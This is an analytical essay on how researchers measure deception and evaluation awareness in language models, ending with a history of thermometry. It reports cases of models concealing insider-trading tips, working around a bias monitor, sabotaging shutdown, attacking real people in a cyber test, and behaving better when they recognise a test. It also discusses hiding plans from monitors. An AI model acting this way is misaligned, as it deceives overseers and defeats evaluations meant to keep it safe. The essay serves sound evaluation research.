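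Researchers could instead tell the trained model that the monitor is off, in words that never appeared in its training. Suppose 70% of its summaries for the disfavoured countries are harsh when the monitor is on and 68% when it is off. With 200 summaries in each condition, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −7 to 11 points. That is consistent with a reflex, although the model might not believe the notice. If the share of harsh summaries fell to 10% with the monitor off and the model began to mention nationality openly, it would seem much more likely that the model had been working around the monitor.

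### The insider-trading bot

In the other hard case, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play a trading bot called Alpha. Alpha is under pressure to make money and receives an inside tip about a merger, but company policy forbids trading on it. If Alpha trades anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information. GPT-4 sometimes hid the tip, although nobody had told it to lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that this is clearly deception, because the model may have taken the scenario as an instruction to play a deceptive character.

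Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, reran the scenario with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one version the manager, Amy, knew nothing about the origin of the trade. In the other she had already heard that Alpha received the tip. The second version corresponds to the sceptical owner, because a denial can't mislead someone who knows the truth. When Amy didn't know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. But this difference depended heavily on how the question to Alpha was worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones.

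These results count against a simple reflex to deny everything. They don't rule out role-play, because the counterfactual test separates reflexes from tactics, and a model can portray a character's tactics. A competent novelist does the same when writing a liar who takes account of what the victims know.

Shkolnikov tried to separate the character's goal from the model's by stating that Alpha was fictional and that the model would receive its own score. Both goals affected the answers. The model's score shifted the answers by about 6 points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen, compared with 1 and 3 for Alpha's profits. This comparison was exploratory, since the models registered Alpha's payoffs less reliably and the two stakes were not equivalent. The prompt also supplied both goals, so neither clearly belonged to the model.

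The table gives the sort of evidence that would favour each explanation.

| Explanation | Loan model | Trading bot |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | It writes equally harsh summaries when the monitor is off | It denies the tip even to a manager who knows about it |
| Role-play | The bias appears only when the prompt casts it as a prejudiced loan officer | It conceals the tip in an obvious story but reports it in realistic work |
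| Intent | It mentions nationality when the monitor is off, and finds a new method when the monitor changes | It conceals the tip only from people who don't know, including in realistic work with real tools |

### Belief, desire and action

Smith and colleagues use a triad of belief, desire and action to explain why these cases are hard. If we know two of them, we can often work out the third. A dog that likes sausages and waits for its owner to leave the room before taking one probably believes that the owner would stop it. We can infer the belief because we saw the action and can safely assume the desire, since most animals want to eat, escape, fight or mate.

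We have no such list of goals for language models. "Reduce the training loss" is an obvious candidate, but it explains a particular answer about as well as "spread your genes" explains why the dog took the sausage. A model's beliefs are also less stable than an animal's, because a prompt can change them. So a wrong answer by itself is consistent with a model that knows the right answer and wants the user to fail, and also with one that wants to help but is mistaken.

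Agents usually offer better evidence than plain conversation, where a model's only actions are more statements. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying agents, but they warn that realistic tasks introduce more possible explanations for the behaviour. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper about evidence for human-like faults in AI, gives the example of a report that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when told to allow it. This looked like self-preservation, but a later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

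Much of this uncertainty exists because nobody has yet run all the tests in the table, which could give clear results. Smith and colleagues think part of it may remain even after testing, as with the forgotten keycard, because several combinations of beliefs and goals might explain a model's behaviour equally well, with no fact about which one it has. They still think strategic deception can be identified in principle, as it can in intelligent animals.

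### A secret that nobody chose

In one of Shkolnikov's experiments, we can say with some confidence that there was no fact about which option the model had secretly chosen. Gemma and Qwen each saw ten numbered options and were told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run contained the same text up to that point, so the model was in the same state every time and had not settled on a different hidden option in each run. When later asked which option it had chosen, it gave answers spread over all ten. When the prompt did specify a secret choice, the models put about 99.9% of their probability on that option.

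A test that asked for the secret twice and counted a changed answer as a lie would therefore be mistaken. It would assume that the model had already chosen a secret, when it hadn't, and defining "lie" more precisely wouldn't fix that. Questions about intent can contain the same mistake. An evaluator might ask what Alpha was planning when it made the trade, but Alpha may have had no plan to conceal anything until Amy asked.

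Chance can also produce something that looks like intent. Shkolnikov showed the models a factual record, asked a yes-or-no question about it and measured which answer had the higher probability before sampling. Sampling sometimes returned a false answer even when the true one was more probable. Where the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one response in five was false. Repeated runs would expose most of these accidents, which can't be identified from a single transcript.

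### The lesson from the chimpanzees

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had counted how often she would produce such an apt pair by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and repeatedly begged for an orange. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

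Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in work on scheming: a reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and language that assumes the model has human motives. They suggest testing whether the behavior depends on the frightening scenario. Researchers often give a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing a task and allowing a shutdown, and report that it sometimes picks the wrong one. If a model were just as inconsistent when told to recommend one dessert and given information that another is better, its inconsistency about shutdown would be poor evidence that it wants to survive.

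Controls seem to matter less when the purpose is to find failures, because a single confirmed case of blackmail refutes the claim that a model never blackmails anyone, however contrived the scenario. But such a case is little evidence of how often the model would do it or why. Gupta and colleagues similarly distinguish between showing what a model does, showing that the behaviour has harmful effects, and showing what causes it. They accept that the first kind of evidence can justify precautions when the possible harm is severe, but they object to papers that go on to describe the behaviour as intentional.

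### Does a written plan prove intent?

Many researchers would answer that the models often write out their intentions. Meinke and colleagues, whom Summerfield and colleagues quote, wrote that their transcripts "generally make it very clear that models understand that they are scheming". One run of the trading scenario is hard to describe as an innocent mistake, because the model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't admit to using inside information and would write a reply that avoided suspicion.

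Summerfield and colleagues call such passages suggestive and point out that written reasoning may only partly reflect how a model reaches its answer. In some experiments, models changed their answers because of a hint and often didn't mention the hint in their reasoning. Evaluators can test whether a written plan has an effect. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes a method that keeps a model's reasoning up to a given sentence, generates many new continuations from there, and records how many end in deception. If 20% of continuations end in deception when they start just before the sentence "I can't admit this" and 85% do when they start just after it, the sentence helped bring about the deception, which is good evidence that the plan influenced the outcome. The test doesn't show whether the plan was the model's or Alpha's, since characters in fiction also have plans.

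Labels based on written plans also miss any deception that a model doesn't write down. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models but worry that a detector trained on them may only learn to recognise talk about deceiving. Later models may be able to plan more without writing, or may write in a code that a monitor can't read.

### Training a belief into a model

Another remedy is to train a model to hold a particular belief and to deny it, so that researchers know in advance what it believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the intended beliefs, so their false statements may not have been lies.

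Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own and tested some of the models' beliefs by observing their behaviour. One model reasoned that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers asked it to translate sentences such as "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form can depend on the speaker's gender. Across new tasks like this, the female and male versions built on Qwen 3.6 27B used the expected gender 78% of the time. This is the kind of evidence the triad requires, because the model acts on a belief it denies.

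Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in the method. To show that a model believes something other than what it says, researchers have to detect the lie, so they can build test cases only from lies that some method already catches. A judge model that read the written reasoning did best on the models the team had trained to lie, partly because the team had kept only the cases where the reasoning revealed the belief.

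### What do probes detect?

Some researchers hope to settle whether a model meant to deceive with probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. A common score is the chance that a probe rates a random lie above a random honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two probes that Cooney and colleagues tested scored 0.91 and 0.87 on lies that a prompt requested, but both fell to 0.75 on the models trained to lie.

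Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) did better in *Telling FIBS* with a more flexible probe trained on 163,016 transcripts. They tested it on eight models that deny having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, and reached a median of 0.91. They did just as well with a much simpler method, which was to ask each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probabilities it gave to admitting and to denying a lie.

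Their worst result shows how hard it is to check a probe. One model deliberately does badly at mathematics in English and denies it, and the probe scored only 0.63 on its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working and that the model may not have believed it had the goal when asked. The score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. But they had kept only denials that a monitor with access to the model's reasoning had flagged as lies, so the probe's result conflicts with the written reasoning. Without an independent way to establish what the model believed, we can't be sure which was wrong.

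Studies also disagree about what probes respond to. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses and concluded that they detect intent rather than particular content. Gupta and colleagues gave two earlier probes harmless falsehoods, such as sarcasm, "wrong answers only" games and an actor reciting a deceptive line. The probes often classified these as deception, so their results can't establish whether Alpha meant to deceive. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that earlier probes failed on falsehoods in role-play and that each failed at least one of three tests for misleading cues, although its own new probe passed.

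Better probes may work on strategic deception after learning from simpler cases. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but point out that we need clear examples of strategic deception to find out. They suggest one way to avoid labelling each lie, which is to have two equally good players compete in a game that rewards lying and give only one of them the lie detector. If that player wins well over half the games, the detector is useful, provided it hasn't just learned the features of that game.

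There may also be nothing for a probe to find. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play a discovered attack, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. Its opponents can learn to expect this, even if no part of the program represents that idea. Smith and colleagues raise the possibility that a model's deception could be similar, with a clear pattern in behaviour but no common internal cause. A negative result from a probe would then be weak evidence of honesty.

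### Which disputes depend on the definition?

Better experiments should be able to show whether the loan model responds to the monitor and whether a trading bot conceals tips in realistic work, but not whose intent counts. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts with free users may believe it has no hidden goal. The denial to free users may therefore be sincere if "the model" means the character in the conversation, but it is false if "the model" means the trained system, which still has the tendency. More data about the system's internal activity would not settle which meaning to use.

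The same choice arises with Alpha. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to actors, whose roles tell us little about their own wishes. One can reply that users mostly deal with one character, the default assistant, so its aims matter even if the underlying system has none. Both positions are reasonable. On the first, evaluators should look for behaviour that persists across many roles, and on the second, they should study the assistant closely.

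Researchers also differ on whether the goal behind a deception can come from the prompt. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit allows this, just as a salesperson who lies on an employer's orders is still lying. Summerfield and colleagues would not call it scheming if the model is only following instructions. A trading bot that hides a tip because it was told it must make profits could meet the first definition but not the second, even if researchers agreed on what it did and why.

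Finally, a definition must specify how much a model's behavior has to depend on what its audience knows. Suppose evaluators call concealment tactical if it is at least 20 percentage points more common when the manager doesn't know. In Shkolnikov's averages, the difference is 33 points for Gemma, which qualifies, and 13 for Qwen, which doesn't. Both models qualify when the questions are framed positively, but neither does when they are framed negatively.

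## Why do measures of situational awareness disagree?

A model's behaviour can depend on whether it thinks it is in a test, as well as on what its audience knows. Evaluators call recognising a test "evaluation awareness", and their figures for it differ widely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026; also reported in Chinese by 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported 43% for Mythos 5.2, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

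### The parts of situational awareness

"Situational awareness" covers at least four things. A model may know facts about itself, such as which company trained it. It may recognise a test, say that it has recognised one, or act differently as a result.

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024) covered seven components of situational awareness. For one component, models had to say whether short pieces of text came from an evaluation or from deployment, meaning ordinary use. Needham and colleagues turned that component into a separate benchmark in 2025, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) describe this history and extend the method to newer models.

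Parts of situational awareness can change in opposite directions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests, in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Opus 4.6 was therefore more aware than its predecessor if "aware" means recognising a test, but less aware if it means saying so.

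### Asking the model directly

Evaluators can show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Li and colleagues did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. They put together 20 questions, including four from Needham and colleagues. For each model, they chose up to five questions that best separated the two kinds of transcript in a fifth of the data. A transcript's score is the share of those questions that the model answered with "evaluation".

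Li and colleagues report the chance that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random deployment transcript. That chance ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Needham and colleagues' highest figures in 2025 were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts.

This method's typical error is that the question may create the suspicion it is meant to detect. In a separate experiment, six models judged real coding sessions and gave them an average score of about 0.5, meaning that they answered "evaluation" about half the time, although none of the sessions was an evaluation. If a question raises every score by the same amount, the order of the transcripts doesn't change, so the 0.76 to 0.89 range is unaffected. But a question may raise suspicion more for ambiguous conversations than for obvious tests, and Li and colleagues acknowledge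 that their method can't measure this.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. For transcripts from two benchmarks, one of software repairs and one of office work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "evaluation" when asked about the motivation behind the interaction (0.00 to 0.05), but nearly always did when asked about the interaction's origin (above 0.89). These answers may not conflict, since a benchmark can reuse a real practical problem that somebody had.

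Results also depend on which model was used in the real conversations. All six models rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, with an average score of 0.41, compared with 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models (lower scores mean more like real use). The gap came mostly from how the models wrote rather than what users asked them to do. A team that compares its test transcripts with another model's real conversations could therefore mistake a difference in style for awareness.

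Li and colleagues treat direct questioning as an upper bound, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which they say nobody has tested.

### Counting unprompted mentions

Evaluators avoid suggesting the answer if they count only what a model says unprompted. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated work as research assistants in an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another language model played the users and generated the tool results. A scanner then searched the transcripts for any mention of a test.

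Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be being tested in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively. But when Souly and colleagues asked the models directly, Opus was slightly better than Sonnet at telling the tests from real use, by two to three percentage points in some comparisons.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested misses awareness that the model doesn't express. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but Souly and colleagues couldn't see its reasoning, and it writes less than the other models when it uses tools. Its rate of zero is therefore weak evidence of whether it recognised the tests.

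The counting rule can also change the rate a great deal. The model that ran the tests could go back to an earlier point and try again, and it often did after the model under test mentioned testing. Suppose it makes three attempts and the model under test mentions a test only in the first. The rate is 100% if a mention in any attempt counts, 33% if the attempts are averaged, and 0% if only the last attempt counts. Souly and colleagues report these measures separately.

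The choice of scenarios also affects measured awareness. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of the testing organisation Apollo Research puts awareness at 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li and colleagues cite an earlier Apollo study in which the same model reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs designed to elicit scheming. Those runs probably contained more signs of being a test.

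### Reading internal activity

Researchers can use probes to look for awareness that a model doesn't put into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple probes on six open-weight models to separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. Each model's best-layer probe scored above 0.7 on the same scale as Li and colleagues' results.

The typical error here is to mistake some other difference between the prompts for awareness. If the evaluation prompts are tidier or contain more multiple-choice questions than the deployment prompts, a probe may detect the format rather than awareness. Even if the model does distinguish tests from deployment internally, the distinction may not affect what it does, so the study treats representation, expression and causal influence as separate questions.

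Anthropic has combined internal readings with what models say. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report published with the model), internal readings suggested that the model considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The analysis also classified individual turns of the conversations:

| Awareness in the turn | Share of turns |
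|---|---|
| None detected | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| Internal only | 6.5% |
| In words only | 0.8% |
| Both internal and in words | 0.3% |

Awareness appeared in 7.6% of all turns. A rate per transcript is higher because a transcript counts if awareness appears even once. If turns were independent, a model with a 7.6% rate per turn would show awareness in 27% of four-turn conversations and 79% of twenty-turn ones. A longer test can therefore produce a higher rate per transcript for the same model.

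The two kinds of evidence seldom agreed. The model expressed awareness in 1.1% of turns, and the internal readings clearly showed it in only about a quarter of those, or 0.3% of all turns. The readings clearly showed it in 6.8% of turns overall. If both methods detect the same state and miss it independently, we can estimate how common it is the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many they catch twice. This gives 6.8% × 1.1% / 0.3%, or about 25% of turns. But if a model can mention a test without being in the internal state that the readings detect, the two methods measure different things and the 25% has no clear meaning.

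### Comparing behaviour

Evaluators can test whether a model acts on its awareness by changing how test-like a task seems and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat. In one version, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. This reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

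The extra line may have changed more than the model's belief about whether it was in a test. A notice that someone is measuring behaviour also sounds like a warning not to cheat, and Kouremetis found that explicit warnings reduced cheating in most models. Evaluators could add a third version of the prompt saying that a customer will review the agent's behaviour. If cheating fell just as much, the model would seem to be responding mainly to being watched, whoever was watching, rather than to recognising a test.

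A small effect is also hard to interpret. Fable 5.1 may have treated the environment as a test from the start, or its behavior may not have depended on whether it was in a test. The comparison covers only one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

### Considering, suspecting and believing

The rates of 96% and 43% for Mythos 5.2 differ partly because they refer to different mental states. AISI's 96% is the share of runs in which the model considered whether it was in an evaluation. Anthropic's 43% is the share of transcripts that a judge scored 6 or more, on a scale from 1 to 10, for internal evidence of awareness. According to cheema, a score that high requires evidence that the awareness shaped "a concrete choice or action". The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. AISI and Anthropic also used different scenarios, so we can't attribute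 the whole gap to the definitions.

Someone who gets emails from their bank may always consider whether they are scams, sometimes suspect that they are, and rarely believe that they are. Models can respond similarly to the possibility that they are being tested. Souly and colleagues found that models often mentioned a possible test, did the task anyway, and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real.

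The table gives invented rates for a model in tests and in similar real work.

| State | Tests | Real work |
|---|---|---|
| Considers that it may be in a test | 96% | 80% |
| Suspects that it is | 45% | 9% |
| Believes that it is | 12% | 1% |

The model nearly always considers the possibility that it is being tested, so this hardly helps to tell tests from real work. Cases where it believes it is being tested are much better evidence, since they are 12 times as common in tests as in real work. A rate of 96% by itself therefore doesn't show that a model is good at recognising tests. Evaluators also need to know how often it considers the same possibility in deployment.

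### Noise, ambiguity and borderline cases

Chance could explain some of the smaller differences. If AISI had used 100 transcripts for each model, the rise from 72% to 80% in correctly identified evaluations would be about 1.3 standard errors. But chance can't explain why Opus 4.6 identified 80% of evaluations and disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. These results seem to disagree because the word "awareness" is used for both recognizing an evaluation and disclosing that recognition. The disagreement disappears once evaluators report the two separately.

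Other cases are borderline because the concept of an evaluation is loose. One of Li and colleagues' transcripts contains a spreadsheet task with a notice that the final message will be graded. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro called the interaction artificial, while GPT-5.4 called it practical on the grounds that real work gets reviewed too. This transcript came from a benchmark, but a company that grades an AI system's work for real customers is both using the system and evaluating it.

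It can also be unclear whether a model was aware. Suppose it finishes a task without mentioning a test, then calls the scenario artificial when someone asks. It may have recognised the test without saying so, worked it out only when asked, or followed a hint in the question. Someone who has just seen a film set in Rome might agree that the streets didn't look Italian, without having thought about it during the film. Smith and colleagues found that models rate MASK prompts as implausible when asked, but this doesn't show whether the models had noticed before the question.

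Evaluators can check the model's internal activity before the question for signs that it recognized the test without saying so. They can also ask a question that hints at the opposite answer, such as "Was this a real customer?", to see how easily the model's answer changes. If the internal signs are weak and the answer changes with the question, there may be no fact about whether the model was already aware.

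In a more serious case, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

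Mythos 5 may have believed while it was acting that its targets were simulated, then changed its mind when asked. Or it may have believed all along that they were real, and the reasoning was an excuse. On Dennett's account of belief, it may be that neither description predicts its behaviour well enough to be correct. Someone who holds the representational account would look inside the model for an answer.

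### How awareness affects other tests

Evaluation awareness also changes the behaviour that other tests measure. People usually want to know how often a model lies in deployment, so any change in its behaviour due to the test is an error. Suppose the model in test B lies in 55% of runs when it acts as if the scenario is real and 20% when it acts as if it is in a test, which it does in 40% of runs. Its score is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 41%. If it never suspects a test in deployment, it will lie 55% of the time there, and the score is 14 points too low. In general:

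error = (a − d) × (t − r)

Here a is the share of evaluation runs in which the model acts as if it is being tested, and d is the corresponding share in deployment. The model lies at rate t when it acts as if it is being tested and at rate r when it doesn't. In the example, the error is (0.4 − 0) × (0.20 − 0.55), or −0.14.

If a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, its awareness causes no error in the score, even if it recognises every test. A high rate of awareness therefore doesn't show how inaccurate a score is. This is why cheema criticises Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which gives rates of awareness but little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour.

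The error is also zero if a equals d, because the model is then just as suspicious in deployment. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, such as fake-looking tool results, from suspicion caused by the task itself. They improved the environment until models could hardly distinguish the test's ordinary coding tasks from real ones. When shown one of each, the best model picked out the test 62% of the time, against 50% by chance. But the models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios, often citing the high stakes. If they would be equally suspicious of such a task in a real company, the test may still represent their behaviour there.

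Repeating test B can't reveal this error. Every run contains the same clues, so the score would stay near 41%. Adding more scenarios, phrasings and judges wouldn't help either if all the scenarios looked equally artificial.

The team has to change the model's awareness while keeping the task the same, for instance by making the environment more realistic or altering the model's internal activity. Comparing runs where the model happened to mention a test with runs where it didn't is less reliable. An extreme scenario may make a model both more suspicious and more likely to lie, so the two groups of runs would differ in more than awareness.

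Hobbhahn reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it had the opposite effect, so awareness probably made the models in those tests look safer than they were. But awareness can also make a model look less safe than it is. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* quotes researchers at Google DeepMind who found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised that a scenario was artificial, and that it took more unethical actions when it treated the scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest. If t in the example were 70% instead of 20%, test B's score would be 61%, which is six points too high.

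A team that knows the size and direction of the error can correct the score. Otherwise, the possible error belongs in the uncertainty budget. An error of up to 14 points in either direction would add a standard uncertainty of 0.081, more than the 0.063 from all the random sources in test B's budget combined. Awareness could also explain the gap between tests A and B, if test A looks more artificial and the model lies less when it recognizes a test.

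Evaluation awareness also affects comparisons between older and newer models. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from near zero to almost the level of American models within a few months.

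Sometimes a developer decides the results are too unreliable to publish. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which left out the full results for three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder. The model often said it was in a test, and Anthropic expected that it was highly aware of being tested even when it didn't say so.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 could have harmed real people whether or not it believed they were simulated.

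## Can evidence ever show that there is no fact to find?

Researchers could run many more tests on Mythos 5 and still disagree about whether it believed its targets were simulated. They might be missing evidence, or there might be no fact about what it believed. Scientists face an easier version of this problem whenever two measurements disagree, and even then they cannot work out why from the data alone.

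### Inaccurate, or measuring something else?

The philosopher Eran Tal argued in 2019 that when measurement procedures disagree, at least one of them may be inaccurate, or they may measure different quantities. Tal claimed that no possible evidence can decide between these two explanations by itself.

The reason is systematic error. Suppose tests A and B still differ by 29 points after both teams have corrected every error they know about. This gap would show that the tests measure different properties only if no unknown error remained, and the teams can't establish that from the scores. Even if both corrected scores were 25%, the tests could still measure different properties, because an unknown error in one test could cancel the difference.

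Agreement within error cannot by itself show that two procedures measure the same quantity. If we allow for errors of any size, even a test of lying and a test of arithmetic would agree, provided one of them had a large enough error. If we allow only for errors that someone has established, the reasoning is circular, because to establish an error we must already know which instruments measure the same thing. For example, we find the error in a bathroom scale by comparing it with something else that we know measures weight.

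Either explanation can therefore absorb whatever the teams find next:

| New result | If the tests measure one property | If they measure two |
|---|---|---|
| A third test gives 26% | Test A is too lenient and test B too harsh | The third test measures a mixture of the two |
| Test B gets a new judge and its score falls to 13% | The old judge was too harsh | The new judge looks for a different property |
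| Test B gets a new judge and its score stays at 41% | The error is somewhere else | The judge was never the problem |
| Both tests rank 20 models in the same order | One test has a constant error | The two properties usually occur together |

Indeterminacy is a third explanation that can also account for all of these results. Each team classified the borderline transcripts in its own way, and a new judge or a third test may classify them differently again.

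### How scientists decide anyway

Tal argues that scientists can justify the choice with a joint model of the quantity and the instruments, which describes how each instrument should respond to its surroundings and to the quantity. They have good reason to think two procedures measure the same quantity if the model brings the procedures' results into agreement, fits other accepted theories and predicts new results. This view is coherentist because the parts of the model support one another and none is certain by itself.

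Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, gives the example of atomic clocks. The definition of the second refers to a caesium atom at absolute zero. No clock can probe an atom that cold, so metrologists use a physical model to correct for the difference. If two clocks at different temperatures disagree by the amount the model predicts, it makes sense to say they measure the same quantity and need different corrections. The corrections come from atomic physics, so metrologists don't have to choose them just to make the clocks agree.

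The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* divides this coherence into two requirements. The assumptions behind a measurement must fit what scientists already accept about the quantity, which helps ensure that they are measuring the right thing. The results must also be consistent across instruments, environments and models, because inconsistent results may reflect the equipment more than the object.

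An evaluator who has only a benchmark can't meet either requirement. They have scenarios and a scoring rule, but no explanation of how a tendency to lie produces a score and no second instrument for comparison. The evaluator would need another test that works differently, estimates of how the judge and the incentives affect each score, and a theory that predicts something neither test has measured yet.

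Suppose the two teams propose that pressure adds 23 points to test B's score and a harsh judge adds another 6. That accounts for the gap between 12% and 41%, but only because the teams chose the numbers to fit. They could then predict that test A's judge will find lies in 35% of test B's transcripts, and that test B's judge will find them in 18% of test A's. If the results are 34% and 19%, the teams have closely predicted data they didn't use to build their model. Someone could still insist that the tests measure different properties, but would have had no reason to expect those figures.

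### Thermometers that disagreed

*How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) summarises the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of a similar problem in physics. In 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers, because even the best ones differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in where they put the boiling point of water. Air pressure explained part of the difference, but boiling was also less regular than people had assumed. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled. "The temperature of boiling water" was too loose a definition, so investigators eventually got a more reliable standard by measuring the steam, in a suitable vessel and at a specified pressure.

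Thermometers that agreed about freezing and boiling could still disagree in between. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, gives these readings in degrees Celsius for thermometers filled with three liquids:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To find out which liquid expands evenly as it gets hotter, you would already need a reliable thermometer. According to *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013), the physicist Ernst Mach thought there was no fact to find, because "equal temperature intervals" has no definite meaning until people choose a standard fluid.

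De Luc tried to settle the matter by mixing hot and cold water. He calculated that equal amounts at freezing and boiling point would end up halfway between the two. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees, on a scale where water boils at 80, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2. De Luc concluded that mercury was best. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton rejected that assumption and expected mixtures to be hotter than De Luc had calculated, while supporters of another theory of heat expected them to be cooler.

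Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, avoided theories of heat as far as possible. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers did not. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made with crystal read 360.5 °C and one made with ordinary glass read 354.0 °C. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C.

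Regnault had shown that air thermometers were consistent, but not that air expands evenly with temperature. They could all have shared the same error. NYU describes a similar weakness in the methods that critics of the potter Josiah Wedgwood used to measure very high temperatures. Wedgwood's own method relied on how much clay shrinks in a furnace. His critics' methods were just as poorly established, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

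The theory came from William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who defined temperature through the physics of heat engines, without reference to any particular fluid. He revised the definition after James Joule's work on energy. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* reports that Joule and Thomson then found by experiment that Regnault's air thermometers agreed closely with the new scale.

### What people learned before the theory

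Before Thomson's theory was established, investigators had learned how to produce a steady reference point and had found that a mercury thermometer's readings depended on its glass. They did this without knowing what temperature was. Evaluators could make similar progress without a theory of lying.

For example, five teams could each build a test for lying from the same written specification and run it on the same model. If their scores range from 38% to 44%, the tests measure something reproducible, although it may not be lying. If the scores range from 20% to 60%, it is too early to ask whether the specification captures lying, because the teams don't yet have a stable result.

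Regnault's test depends on the principle that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation, which Chang calls the principle of single value. Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can justify this principle. The test therefore assumes that there is a fact to find and can't prove it. If no type of thermometer had passed, Regnault could have blamed the instruments or doubted that temperature had a definite value. If several types had passed but disagreed, he could not have used the test to decide which to trust.

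### A quantity that turned out not to exist

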